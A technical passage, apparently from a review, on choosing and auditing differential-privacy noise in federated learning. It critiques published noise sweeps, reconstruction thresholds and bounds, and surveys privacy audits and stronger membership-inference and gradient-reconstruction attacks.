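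At σ = 3, Wei and colleagues report the same ε of 1.528 for every value of C, because their privacy accounting uses σ and not C. The attack's success still ranges from 0% at C = 4 to 71% at C = 0.5.

The explanation lies in how long the update is compared with C. After clipping, an update u has length min(‖u‖, C), and the noise in any one direction has standard deviation σC. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

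min(‖u‖, C) / (σC) = ‖u‖/(σC) if ‖u‖ ≤ C, and 1/σ if ‖u‖ > C.

An update shorter than C keeps its length but receives noise scaled to C, so raising C lowers its signal-to-noise ratio. Clipping shortens an update longer than C to length C, so its signal and noise both scale with C and their ratio stays the same. For an update of length 1 at σ = 3, the ratio is 1/12 at C = 4, 1/6 at C = 2, and 1/3 at any C of 1 or less.

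If most of the attacked gradients were shorter than C, the attack's success should depend on the product σC and hardly at all on σ alone. The published results show this pattern when grouped by σC. Each cell lists its percentages in the same order as the settings in the second column.

| σC | Settings (σ, C) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (6, 1), (3, 2), (2, 3) | 10%, 28%, 29% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
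| 4 | (4, 1), (2, 2), (1, 4) | 43%, 46%, 47% | 15%, 16%, 17% | 16%, 19%, 19% |
| 3 | (6, 0.5), (3, 1), (1, 3) | 60%, 64%, 66% | 31%, 31%, 33% | 25%, 31%, 34% |
| 2 | (4, 0.5), (2, 1), (1, 2) | 70%, 76%, 77% | 50%, 58%, 56% | 56%, 59%, 63% |

The main exception is MNIST at σC = 6, where the attack did much worse at C = 1 than at C = 2 or 3. Clipping to 1 may have shortened some of those gradients while the noise stayed the same.

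So the sweep mostly tuned the noise per coordinate, while the formal guarantee depends only on σ. This has two consequences for anyone copying the procedure.

Several settings can stop the attack with almost the same model accuracy but very different privacy guarantees. On CIFAR-10, the three settings with σC = 6 all stopped it, with accuracies of 61.1%, 61.3% and 61.3% and reported ε values of 0.678, 1.528 and 2.581. Choosing σ = 6 with C = 1 would have lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, well within sampling error, and more than halved the ε of the chosen setting. On LFW, the rule led to σ = 2 with C = 3 instead of σ = 6 with C = 1 for a gain of 0.4 points, measured on only 756 images, where the sampling error is about 1.8 points. A better rule is to take the largest σ among the passing settings whose accuracies are too close to distinguish.

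Second, a large C protects typical clients much more than unusual ones. With σ = 3 and C = 4, an update of length 1 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/12. A client with rare or mislabelled data may send an update of length 4, whose ratio is 1/3. An attack can fail on all 100 ordinary images in a test because their gradients are short, which is weak evidence that the client with the long update is protected. The guarantee covers that client because σ sets the ratio for an update of length C.

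A team can reduce this difference by choosing C from measured update lengths. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning*, suggest the median length, so that clipping shortens half the updates to length C. They also found that gradients shrink during training, so a C that suits the first round is too large later. With record-level noise and a C that fell steadily from 6 to 2 over 100 rounds, their model reached 97.5% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.0% without privacy. ModelCloak has a dynamic variant that is also based on gradients shrinking during training.

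### What an error of 1.4 means

The whole sweep depends on the rule that the attack fails if its error is above 1.4. Wei and colleagues call the error a mean squared error, but they describe the cut-off as an empirical threshold for the "l2 difference" between two images. That term normally means the Euclidean distance, which is very different from the mean squared error.

The group's published code supports the second reading. In *CPL attack*, the code for the 2020 attack, the error is the Euclidean distance between two images with pixel values from 0 to 1. A disabled line would save that distance to a file with "mse" in its name. ModelCloak follows the same attack procedure but may measure error differently.

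On this reading, a Euclidean distance of 1.4 between MNIST images is a mean squared error of 1.4²/784 = 0.0025 per pixel, or a PSNR of 10 · log₁₀(1/0.0025) = 26 decibels. A reconstruction at 25 decibels therefore counts as a failed attack, even though it would normally be easy to read. Colour images of 32 × 32 pixels have 3,072 values instead of 784, so the same cut-off requires the attacker to reach about 32 decibels. This may partly explain why CIFAR-10 and LFW seemed to need less noise than MNIST.

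Wei and colleagues also report errors of 4.84 for MNIST, 2.69 for CIFAR-10 and 2.62 for LFW at the settings they chose. If these are Euclidean distances, they correspond to 15.2, 26.3 and 26.5 decibels. A typical pixel in the LFW images would then be off by about 12 brightness levels out of 255, and the faces would probably be recognisable even though the attacks were counted as failures. When the 2020 attack really failed on colour images, because most of the gradient entries had been removed, the errors correspond to distances of roughly 19 to 32.

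The threshold is no better if 1.4 is a mean over pixels between 0 and 1, because the mean squared error between two valid images cannot exceed 1. The attack's output can still exceed 1.4 when noise disrupts the search, since the search does not keep pixels within that range. But an attacker could clip the output to valid pixel values, and every attempt would then count as a success.

### A check against the single-release limit

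The limit for a single noisy release offers a way to test whether these success rates are possible at all. Suppose the attacker receives pure noise with no update in it. Whatever the attack returns is then a blind guess. Write κ for the highest share of images that a blind guess could match within the cut-off. The real message differs from pure noise only by a clipped update of length at most C, so the argument that limits membership attacks also limits reconstruction:

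success rate ≤ Φ(1/σ + Φ⁻¹(κ)).

With σ = 3, a success rate of 71% requires κ to be at least 59%. If the clients clipped each of the network's three layers separately, as the group did in 2021, the minimum κ is 49%.

If the cut-off of 1.4 is a Euclidean distance, a blind guess would almost never match a handwritten digit. Even at κ = 1%, the limit for σ = 3 is 2.3%, far below the reported 71%, so the attacked gradients must have been longer, or the noise smaller, than the description implies. The gradients may not have been clipped, since the code for the 2020 attack adds noise to them without clipping. If the cut-off is per pixel, κ is 100% and the reported rates are possible, but an attacker who ignored the update and submitted a plain grey image would score above the 0% recorded in every passing cell.

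Either way, the published grid is poor evidence about a system that really clips updates to C and adds noise of σC. A team can avoid the problem by running the attack on pure noise, to see how often it meets the success criterion by luck, and by logging the length of the clipped update and the standard deviation of the noise in the message the attacker receives.

### The lower bound on reconstruction error

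Wei and colleagues support the experiment with a proposition. If the model has d weights, they state that any reconstruction x_rec of an image x satisfies

‖x − x_rec‖ ≥ σ√d.

They start from the claim that the distance between the two images is at least the length of the noise divided by the length of the gradient. The noise has length about σC√d and the clipped gradient has length at most C, so under this claim the distance is at least about σ√d.

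The bound cannot be right. Two MNIST images with pixels between 0 and 1 are at most √784 = 28 apart. At σ = 5 the bound exceeds 28 once the model has 32 weights, and for a tiny network of 13,700 weights it requires a distance of about 585. The bound also contradicts the experiment. At σ = 1 it implies that any model with two or more weights is safe, because σ√d exceeds 1.4, yet the attack succeeded in every σ = 1 cell on all three datasets, up to 82% of the time. At σ = 5 the reported error of 4.84 is below the bound even for a model with a single weight.

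The derivation has two errors. In a correct version, if the gradient changes by at most l per unit of change in the image, and some image x* produces exactly the noisy gradient, then x* is at least ‖noise‖/l away from the original. Wei and colleagues use the length of the gradient instead of l, but the two need not be equal. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, keep l in their version of the bound.

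The second mistake is harder to fix. When a model has more weights than an image has pixels, almost no noisy gradient corresponds exactly to any image. The attacker therefore looks for the image whose gradient is closest, and most of the noise doesn't affect that search. Ren and Zhang avoid this problem by assuming that every gradient comes from some image, which cannot be true for a model of that size if l is finite.

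The length of the noise can greatly overstate an attacker's error. Suppose a pixel has brightness x between 0 and 1, and a client sends 10,000 numbers that all equal x/100. The update has length x, so clipping at C = 1 doesn't change it. With σ = 0.1, each number gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, at least ten times the number itself, and the noise vector has a length of about 10. An attacker who averages the numbers and multiplies by 100 cancels most of the noise and recovers x to within about 0.1, whereas the bound would put the error at 10 or more.

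The measured attacks are therefore the only support for ModelCloak's choice of σ, and a team shouldn't cite the proposition as a guarantee.

### Units of noise

A σ value from one paper often can't be used directly in another system, because authors use the same symbol for different quantities. The table shows one choice, σ = 5 with C = 2, in the forms a reader may see.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
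| Noise multiplier, σ | 5 |
| Standard deviation per coordinate, σC | 10 |
| Variance per coordinate, σ²C² | 100 |
| Typical length of the whole noise vector, for 13,700 weights | 1,170 |
| Standard deviation per coordinate on an average of 100 updates, if the server adds the noise once | 0.1 |

Many papers on reconstruction report the noise per coordinate, which doesn't determine the privacy guarantee unless the clipping bound C is also known. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives σ = 0.01 if C = 1, but σ = 1 if C = 0.01. If the updates aren't clipped, σ is undefined and there is no finite ε. For example, the code for the 2020 attack adds Laplace noise with scale 0.01 (a standard deviation of about 0.014) to unclipped gradients.

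Researchers can also confuse the noise multiplier with the noise's standard deviation. In a list of settings from earlier work, Wei, Liu and colleagues give σ = 0.012 with C = 15 for McMahan and colleagues' phone-keyboard model, beside other papers' σ = 6 with C = 4. A noise multiplier of 0.012 would give almost no protection. But McMahan and colleagues added their noise to the average over many users, and 0.012 is probably the standard deviation of that noise. With 1,250 users in a round, one user can move the average by at most 15/1,250 = 0.012, so the noise multiplier would be 1.

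To compare two noise settings, a reader needs to know whether each number is a multiplier or a standard deviation, whether the noise is added to one update, the sum or the average, and what the clipping bound C was. In every case, the noise multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the largest change one client can make to the quantity the noise is added to.

### A recent defence tuned on reconstructions

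Researchers still choose noise by this method. Ren and Zhang trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD at two noise settings and measured how closely five reconstruction attacks could reproduce the images. Without a defence, the model was 91.2% accurate and the reconstructions had an average SSIM of 0.55. Accuracy fell to 87.1% and SSIM to 0.46 at a noise setting of 0.001, and to 85.1% and 0.17 at 0.004. The units of these settings are again unclear, because the paper's formula for DP-SGD adds noise directly to the gradient, while its error bound multiplies σ by a clipping norm, C. The formula and the bound agree if C = 1, but both noise settings are then far too small for the single-release limit to rule anything out.

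Ren and Zhang's own defence, near orthogonal gradient projection (NODE), aims to conceal more for the same loss of accuracy. The client draws Gaussian noise, removes the part parallel to the true gradient g, and rescales the rest so that the message has a fixed cosine similarity with g. At a cosine of 0.2 the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient, and at 0.1 it is 9.9 times as long. On chest X-rays, lowering the cosine from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 89.3% and cut the SSIM of one strong attack's reconstructions from 0.29 to 0.06. For this reason, Ren and Zhang recommend 0.1 for sensitive data.

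They also state that NODE has the same differential-privacy guarantee as DP-SGD with σ = tan θ/b, where θ is the angle between the message and g, and b limits how much longer one record's gradient can be than the average gradient. For a cosine of 0.2 and b = 1, this gives σ = 4.9. But DP-SGD at σ = 4.9 adds noise of 4.9C to each weight, whereas in NODE 4.9‖g‖ is the length of the whole noise vector. In a network with 11 million weights, roughly the size of theirs, the noise on each weight is about 3,300 times smaller than the comparison implies.

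More noise of the same kind would not help, because NODE leaves the direction of g free of noise, and a membership attacker measures in exactly that direction. Take the record (1, 0.5) from the earlier example, whose gradient is (2, 1, 2). At a cosine of 0.2, the client might send (8.57, −12.15, 2). The division attack returns about (4.3, −6.1), which looks nothing like the record, so a reconstruction test passes. An attacker with the right candidate record computes its gradient and takes the inner product with the message:

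2 × 8.57 + 1 × (−12.15) + 2 × 2 ≈ 9,

which is the squared length of (2, 1, 2). The noise is orthogonal to the gradient, so the result is 9 whatever noise the client draws. A wrong candidate with gradient (1, 2, 2), which also has squared length 9, gives about −11.7. The attacker can confirm the right record from one message with near certainty, and no finite ε describes the protection, however badly the reconstructions come out.

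## What zero observed successes can show

The sweep keeps the most accurate setting at which no attack succeeded. A finite number of failed attacks only puts an upper limit on the attack's true success rate, which may still be above zero. Picking the setting from many candidates raises that limit. A team can calculate the limit and this increase before it runs any attacks.

### The limit after n failures

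Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an attack succeeds in none of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the limit, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

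| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Wei and colleagues attacked 100 images in each cell of their grid, so a zero is compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%. At that rate, a server that attacked one image from each of 1,000 clients would recover about 30 images.

The limit also applies to an average over the people tested. Suppose 300 of 100,000 patients (0.3%) were always exposed and the rest never were. A random sample of 1,000 patients would miss all 300 about 5% of the time.

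### Choosing among many settings

If an attack has a 2% chance of succeeding against a noise setting, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If the team independently tests five such settings, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.867⁵, or 51%. Choosing the most accurate setting that passes makes this worse, because that setting usually has little noise and is therefore more likely than the others to have passed by luck.

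One remedy is to make a statement that holds for all the cells at once. With 30 cells, the team divides the 5% error allowance by 30, and the limit after 100 failures becomes

1 − (0.05/30)^(1/100) = 6.2%.

This holds even if the cells share images or models, as long as the attempts within each cell are independent. But bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 6,400 attempts per cell, or 192,000 in total.

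Fresh confirmation trials require far fewer attacks. The team uses the sweep only to choose a setting, then attacks that setting again with new records and new noise. The new results had no influence on the choice, so the simple formula applies, and 3,000 failed attacks give a limit of 0.1%. The sweep's 100 attempts in each of 30 cells bring the total to 6,000 attacks instead of 192,000. When people have to judge the reconstructions, as in the four hospitals' specification, a looser limit may be all that is practical. With five reviewers per attempt, a limit of 1% takes 299 attempts and 1,495 judgements.

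The team also needs a rule for what to do if the confirmation fails. If it adds a little noise and retests until some setting passes, each unsafe setting it tries (one with a true rate above 0.1%) has up to a 5% chance of passing, and these chances add up. The team can avoid this problem by fixing an order in advance, starting with the noisiest candidate, and testing settings with less and less noise until one fails. It can then end up with an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one it tests passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

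### Attempts that are not independent

All these limits assume independent attempts, and attack tests often break that assumption. Suppose a team restarts a reconstruction attack ten times on each of ten noisy gradients and counts 100 attempts. If the noise draw largely determines whether any restart can succeed, the team effectively has ten trials, and its limit is 26% instead of 3%. It should count the ten restarts on each gradient as one attempt, which succeeds if any restart does.

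Attacks on the same model share its weights, so 3,000 attempts on 20 random initialisations provide only 20 trials of whether some initialisations leak more than others. Images from one client can also share a scanner, a photographer or a patient. The confirmation trials should therefore each use a new record and a new noise draw, and together cover every client and as many initialisations as the team can test.

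### From membership attacks to a lower bound on ε

A limit on one attack's success rate says nothing about ε. Successful membership attacks do, because the definition of differential privacy constrains their error rates. Let S be the set of outputs at which the attacker answers "member". The probability of S is the TPR when the target is in the data and the FPR when it is not, so an (ε, δ) guarantee requires

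TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and hence ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), a study of errors in privacy software, sets out the usual steps of an audit. The auditor flips a coin to decide whether to include a canary, runs the training, and scores the output for signs of the canary. After repeating this, the auditor counts the errors at some threshold, puts confidence limits on the two rates, and converts them into a lower bound on ε.

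Suppose a team trains 1,000 times with a canary client and 1,000 times without. The attack answers "member" in 300 runs of the first group and 10 of the second. The raw rates, 30% and 1%, would give ε ≥ ln 30 = 3.4. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each rate, the TPR is at least 27.2% and the FPR at most 1.83%. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the team can then say with 95% confidence that

ε ≥ ln((0.272 − 0.00001)/0.0183) ≈ 2.7.

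If the team believed it was making a single release at σ = 2, where ε is 2.0, this result would be strong evidence of a mistake, such as scaling the noise to the wrong clipping norm.

Auditors who try several canaries face the same selection problem as a sweep. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of user-level privacy in a method for generating synthetic data, handles this by dividing the error allowance. It also computes a second bound from the attacker's "non-member" answers and takes the larger of the two. Five canaries with four rate limits each make 20 limits, so an equal split of 5% leaves 0.25% for each. This would lower the bound in the example above from 2.7 to about 2.4.

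### Why an audit cannot give an upper limit

An audit can only give a lower bound on ε. Suppose the server failed to add any noise, and the attack made no mistakes in 100 runs with the canary and 100 without. The true ε is infinite, but the audit's 95% lower bound is only 3.3, because zero false positives in 100 runs are still compatible with a false positive rate of 3.6%.

More runs would raise that bound, but they can't make up for a poor attack. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that the true ε depends on the worst combination of dataset, canary and set of outputs, which an auditor can't always find. A low audit result may mean the system leaks little, the canary was badly chosen, or the team ran too few trials.

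Knowing the form of the noise can raise the bound a great deal. If the team is sure that the example is a single release with Gaussian noise, it can use the formula for that case. The same limits, 27.2% and 1.83%, then require

1/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(0.272) − Φ⁻¹(0.0183) ≈ 1.48,

so σ is at most 0.67 and ε is at least about 7. The general inequality gave only 2.7 from the same 2,000 runs because it has to allow for every possible mechanism.

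### CANIFE: one crafted canary and 100 mock rounds

Few federations can train 2,000 times. Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022), in *CANIFE*, audited single rounds instead. Their attacker is a rogue client who sees only the noisy sum of the updates and can influence it only through its own training data. The client crafts one record z whose gradient g(z) points away from everybody else's updates. Using mock clients built from public data, with updates uᵢ, it adjusts z to minimise

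Σᵢ ⟨uᵢ, g(z)⟩² + max(C − ‖g(z)‖, 0)².

The first term makes the canary's gradient orthogonal to the other updates, and the second makes it at least as long as the clipping norm. The attacker then measures the noisy sum along the canary's update, as in the test for a single release. With C = 1 and a perfect canary, the measurements would have a standard deviation of σ. In a test with σ = 0.423 and 64 clients that each held one CIFAR-10 image, the measured standard deviation was 0.478, so the crafted canary was close to ideal.

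For each audit, Maddock and colleagues froze the model and ran 100 mock rounds, with the canary in about half of them. They converted the attack's error rates into an ε for the round, calculated the noise multiplier that would produce it, and combined these values over the training run. Crafting a canary took at most ten minutes on a laptop. The measured ε for a round was four to five times lower than the theoretical one. For a model trained on celebrity photographs with a guarantee of ε = 50, the combined estimate was about 6.

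That 6 is not an upper limit on the leakage. With 100 rounds, the estimate for a round can't exceed 3.89 unless the attack makes no mistakes. When Maddock and colleagues trained a text model without noise, the estimates repeatedly reached that limit, although the true ε was infinite. They also chose the threshold that gave the largest estimate on the same 100 scores, which biases the result upwards. The combined figure is therefore an estimate for one attack and not a guaranteed statistical lower bound.

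### Random canary clients in a single training run

Freezing a real federation for 100 rounds wastes the clients' time. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues avoided this in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) by adding many canary clients to the ordinary training run. Each canary client picks a random direction and sends an update of length C in that direction whenever the server selects it.

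In a model with many weights, random directions are almost orthogonal to one another and to every real update, so they can serve as canaries without being specially designed. The cosine of the angle between a random direction and any independent vector is nearly normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d for d weights. The auditor therefore knows the distribution of cosines between the final model and canaries left out of training, without running the training again. They measure the cosines for the canaries that were included, fit a normal distribution to them, and calculate ε from the two distributions. In simulations of a single Gaussian release with a true ε of 3.0 and ten million weights, the estimates averaged 3.00 with a standard deviation of 0.08.

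Andrew and colleagues then trained a next-word model with 4.1 million weights on data from 341,000 users of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Each user took part in one round. Adding 1,000 canary clients lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 points. For an attacker who sees every round's combined update, they used each canary's highest cosine across all rounds and tracked another 1,000 canaries that never took part. They also calculated conventional 95% lower bounds, which could not exceed 6.24 with this many canaries.

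| σ | Proven ε | Every round: lower bound | Every round: estimate | Final model: lower bound | Final model: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6.24 | 45,800 | 2.88 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 6.24 | 382 | 1.11 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 5.05 | 89.4 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 0.41 | 2.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

At σ = 0.0496, the estimate of 382 is higher than the proven limit of 300, so the fitted curves overshoot there. At σ = 0.2317, the estimate of 2.69 is far below the proven limit of 30, partly because the proof assumes an attacker who knows which round the target took part in, whereas this attack has to search all 2,048 rounds.

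A team that chose σ = 0.2317 from the last column would have an estimated ε of 0.57. Andrew and colleagues regard their estimate as evidence that this particular attack would be unlikely to succeed, and they warn against treating it as a formal bound on the worst case. The estimate describes the real risk only if no much stronger attack exists.

Their comparison with CANIFE shows how much such estimates can differ. On a small image classifier with a proven ε of 34.5, CANIFE's estimate averaged 0.88 and theirs averaged 6.8. A conventional lower bound from random canaries averaged 1.82, so CANIFE's estimate was too low for an attacker who can send any update. Maddock and colleagues deliberately excluded such attackers, which explains some of the difference.

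### Auditing records in one run

A federation of four hospitals cannot add 1,000 canary clients, but it can add canary patients. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that suits this case. The auditor flips a separate coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, then trains the model once. If the auditor can see the whole training process, each canary's score is the sum, over all steps, of the inner product of its clipped gradient with the change in the model. The auditor guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

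Ignoring δ, a mechanism with privacy parameter ε allows each guess to be right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 88% at ε = 2 and 98.2% at ε = 4. The guesses all come from one model and are not independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that this doesn't matter, because the number of correct guesses is still no more likely to be large than if each were an independent trial with that probability. If 90 guesses out of 100 are right, the true probability is at least 83.6% with 95% confidence, so

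ε ≥ ln(0.836/0.164) ≈ 1.6.

If all 100 are right, the bound is ln(0.9705/0.0295) = 3.5, where 2.95% is the same limit as for 100 failed attacks. The theorem applies only to lower bounds on ε, so it doesn't justify treating dependent reconstruction failures as independent when calculating an upper limit on an attack's success.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) identifies random inclusion, decided here by coin flips, as the main assumption that makes audits of this kind valid. If a hospital included its older patients and left out the younger ones, an attack could guess membership from age even if the model leaked nothing.

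Steinke and colleagues planted 5,000 canaries in CIFAR-10 training and could insert any gradient. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced accuracy from 78% to 76%. They reported the best result over several numbers of guesses and acknowledge that this makes the true confidence lower than the stated 95%. Choosing the number of guesses on separate data would avoid this loss of confidence.

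### How much a one-run audit misses

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) explains why these bounds fall short even when the auditor makes the best possible guesses. It illustrates each reason with a mechanism that provides no privacy (ε is infinite) but whose privacy loss a one-run audit barely detects.

The first mechanism is a variant of "name and shame" that publishes one random record, so the auditor has to guess blindly about almost all the others. The second publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. In a single run the auditor will probably see nothing, and the expected share of correct guesses is only 1/2 + p/2. The third publishes whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Someone who knows all but one of the bits can work out the last one, but an auditor who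 has randomised all of them learns nothing about any single bit.

Keinan and colleagues call the third problem interference. It is the most serious of the three for DP-SGD because each step adds many gradients together. They audited a model with 1,000 weights, trained for 100 steps at ε = 2. With one canary per weight and 100 guesses, the average lower bound was 0.49. If the guesses had been as accurate as ε = 2 allows, the bound would have been about 1.5, so sampling error explains only about a third of the gap. Placing eight canaries on each weight raised the bound to 0.62, because the auditor could choose the 100 clearest cases from a larger pool. Beyond a certain number of canaries, interference outweighed that benefit. In a simpler one-step test, they reduced interference by telling the auditor the right answer after each guess, which improved later guesses about canaries on the same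 weight.

In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) obtained much tighter bounds by using the canaries' scores directly instead of turning them into yes-or-no guesses. A canary's total score is a sum over many training steps, so its distribution is close to normal. They fit one normal curve to the included canaries and another to the excluded ones, then report the smallest ε compatible with the uncertainty in both fits. On CIFAR-10 at a proven ε of 8, this gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 for Steinke and colleagues' method and 4.7 for a later refinement. The tighter bound depends on the scores being normally distributed, and the auditor has to see the noisy gradient at every step. They tested the method on centrally trained models, not in a federation.

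With 500 canary patients and the original one-run method, the four hospitals could not obtain a lower bound on ε above 5.1, even if every guess were right. That is high enough to expose a system that claims ε = 2 but adds no noise. However, a result of 0.5 would not justify lowering σ, because a correctly built system at ε = 2 could easily produce it.

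## When a stronger attack succeeds at the same noise

How well an attack succeeds depends on its method as well as on the noise. A sweep varies only the noise, so the smallest sufficient noise it finds has been shown to be sufficient only against the attack the team ran. Several researchers have instead kept the noise fixed and changed the attack.

### The NIST genomics exercise

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an exercise in which participants attacked federated models trained on genetic data. Bertoli (2026), *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, describes the membership inference task and the attack that ranked first on two of its three privacy settings. Four clients trained classifiers to predict the colour of a soybean's seed coat from 125,767 gene variants. The three settings were no noise, record-level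 noise at ε = 200, and record-level noise at ε = 10. The attacker was a server that could query each client's model and knew which records one colluding client had used.

Bertoli compared two attacks on the colluding client's model. The first was a simplified version of LiRA. The server had too few records to train shadow models, so it measured how the model's loss varied across known non-members and flagged records with an unusually low loss. The second attack combined the loss with the scores of seven classifiers that estimated membership from the model's predictions. A final classifier learned from the colluding client's records how to weight these eight signals.

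The test had 13 members and 103 non-members, so at an FPR of 1% the attack could mislabel only one non-member as a member. The last column comes from a separate simulation of 50 federated rounds.

| Training | Members found by simplified LiRA | Members found by combined attack | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 12 of 13 | 6 of 13 | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 0 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 80–85% |
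| ε = 10 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 16–47% |

Without noise, simplified LiRA found twice as many members as the combined attack. A team that picked its attack by testing unprotected models would have chosen LiRA, found no members at ε = 200 and accepted that setting, even though the combined attack found 30.8% of members there. This result doesn't contradict the privacy guarantee, which is so loose at ε = 200 that it permits near-certain identification.

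A team would want to stop at ε = 200 because the model is much more accurate there than at ε = 10. At ε = 200, it reached 83–85% accuracy with one or five local epochs (passes through the client's data per round) and 79.8% with 20. At ε = 10, it ended between 16% and 47%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four colours.

Thirteen members are too few for a precise comparison. If the two attacks were equally good, there would still be a 1-in-16 chance that the combined attack found all four of the members that only one attack found. The combined attack may also have had an unfair advantage. By the published counts, all 13 members were among the 23 presumed members used to train the seven classifiers. Bertoli cross-validated only the final classifier, so the other seven may have identified some records because they had been trained on them.

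A blind test on 73 other records avoids that problem. The attacker had to assign each record to a client or to none, and random assignment would get about 19 right. At ε = 200, the combined attack got 28 right and a cruder LiRA-like rule got 15, a gap that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. At ε = 10, they got 18 and 19 right, respectively. The test therefore supports the main finding, but the best rival entry at ε = 200 got 21 right, and the combined attack's lead over it was not statistically significant.

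The zeros at ε = 10 are weak evidence too. With 13 members, an attack that finds none could still have a true success rate of almost 21%.

### Five reconstructions of one noisy update

The ranking of reconstruction attacks can also change once a client adds noise. In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) attacked clients that each trained on 50 images of handwritten characters, making ten passes in batches of five. The server saw only the total change in the weights. To reconstruct the images, it simulated the client's training on dummy images and adjusted those images until the simulated change matched the real one.

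The full attack keeps a separate copy of each image for each of the ten passes, then matches up the copies and averages them. It also penalises differences between passes, because the client uses the same images each time. One variant drops the penalty, and another uses a single shared copy of each image for all the passes. An older kind of attack treats the whole update as one gradient.

The clients did not clip their updates, so the table gives the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate instead of a noise multiplier. The attack columns give the share of images each attack recovered.

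| Noise per coordinate | Model accuracy | Full attack | No penalty | Shared copy | One gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 65.5% | 50.6% | 59.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 68.9% | 48.0% | 36.8% | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.03 | 66.1% | 17.2% | 13.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Without noise, the shared-copy variant did almost as well as the full attack. With noise of 0.03, it recovered 2.8% of the images, or between one and two per client, while the full attack recovered between eight and nine per client. It also did worse than the one-gradient attack, which had been by far the weakest. The full attack probably does better because averaging ten separately fitted copies cancels some of the error.

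A fifth attack, which simulates one step per pass, recovered 56.0% without noise and 4.5% at 0.03. A team with a limit of 5% would therefore accept this noise level if it tested with any of the three weakest attacks, but reject it if it tested with either of the other two.

A server that tuned its attack for the noise might recover even more than 17.2%, because Dimitrov and colleagues tuned their settings on single-gradient updates and reused them for the noisy ones. But they also assumed that the server knew how many images of each character the client had, which a real server would have to estimate.

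### Why clipping stops some attacks and not others

Clipping provides a simpler example of how an attack's design can make it fail. Many early attacks look for an image whose gradient has the smallest Euclidean distance to the one the client sends. In the earlier example, clipping at C = 1.5 leaves the true record's gradient, (2, 1, 2), at a distance of 1.5 from the message, so the attack may return a wrong record with a shorter gradient. Geiping and colleagues' attack avoids this problem because it ignores the gradient's length.

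Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, measured this difference on small photographs of faces. With clipping at 4 and no noise, the distance-based attack Deep Leakage from Gradients (DLG) reached a PSNR of 6.8 decibels, while Geiping and colleagues' attack reached 12.7. A team that tested only DLG would have overestimated how much protection clipping provides.

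An attacker can also repair the distance-based method. The server measures the length of each layer of the gradient it receives, takes that as the clipping norm, and clips its own candidates to the same length before comparing them. This is a basic adaptive attack because the server applies the defence to its own candidates.

### How knowledge of real data offsets noise

An attacker doesn't know the random draw, so they can't apply the same noise to a guess at the data behind the message. They can still discard guesses that don't look like real data.

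Suppose an attacker has a noisy estimate of an image with 1,000 pixels between 0 and 1, and the error in each pixel has standard deviation 0.3. The PSNR is about 10.5 decibels. Now suppose that images of this kind vary in only 20 independent directions, which the attacker has learned from public examples. The attacker keeps the part of the estimate that lies in those directions and discards the rest. The true image is unaffected, but only 20/1,000 of the squared error remains, so the typical error per pixel falls to

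0.3 · √(20/1,000) ≈ 0.042,

and the PSNR rises to about 27.5 decibels. The client's noise has not changed.

Real photographs don't fit such a simple description, but a generative model can play a similar role. Generative Gradient Leakage (GGL), an attack by Li and colleagues, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network that learns to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image. GGL searches over these lists instead of over pixels. Li and colleagues trained the GAN on 162,000 photographs of faces and attacked gradients computed from other photographs in the same collection.

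With noise of 0.1 per coordinate, GGL scored a PSNR of 11.1 decibels, compared with 1.9 to 3.1 for four older attacks. A plain mid-grey image would score at least 6 decibels, because its mean squared error is at most 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The older attacks did worse than that, so their failure reflects their search methods more than the noise.

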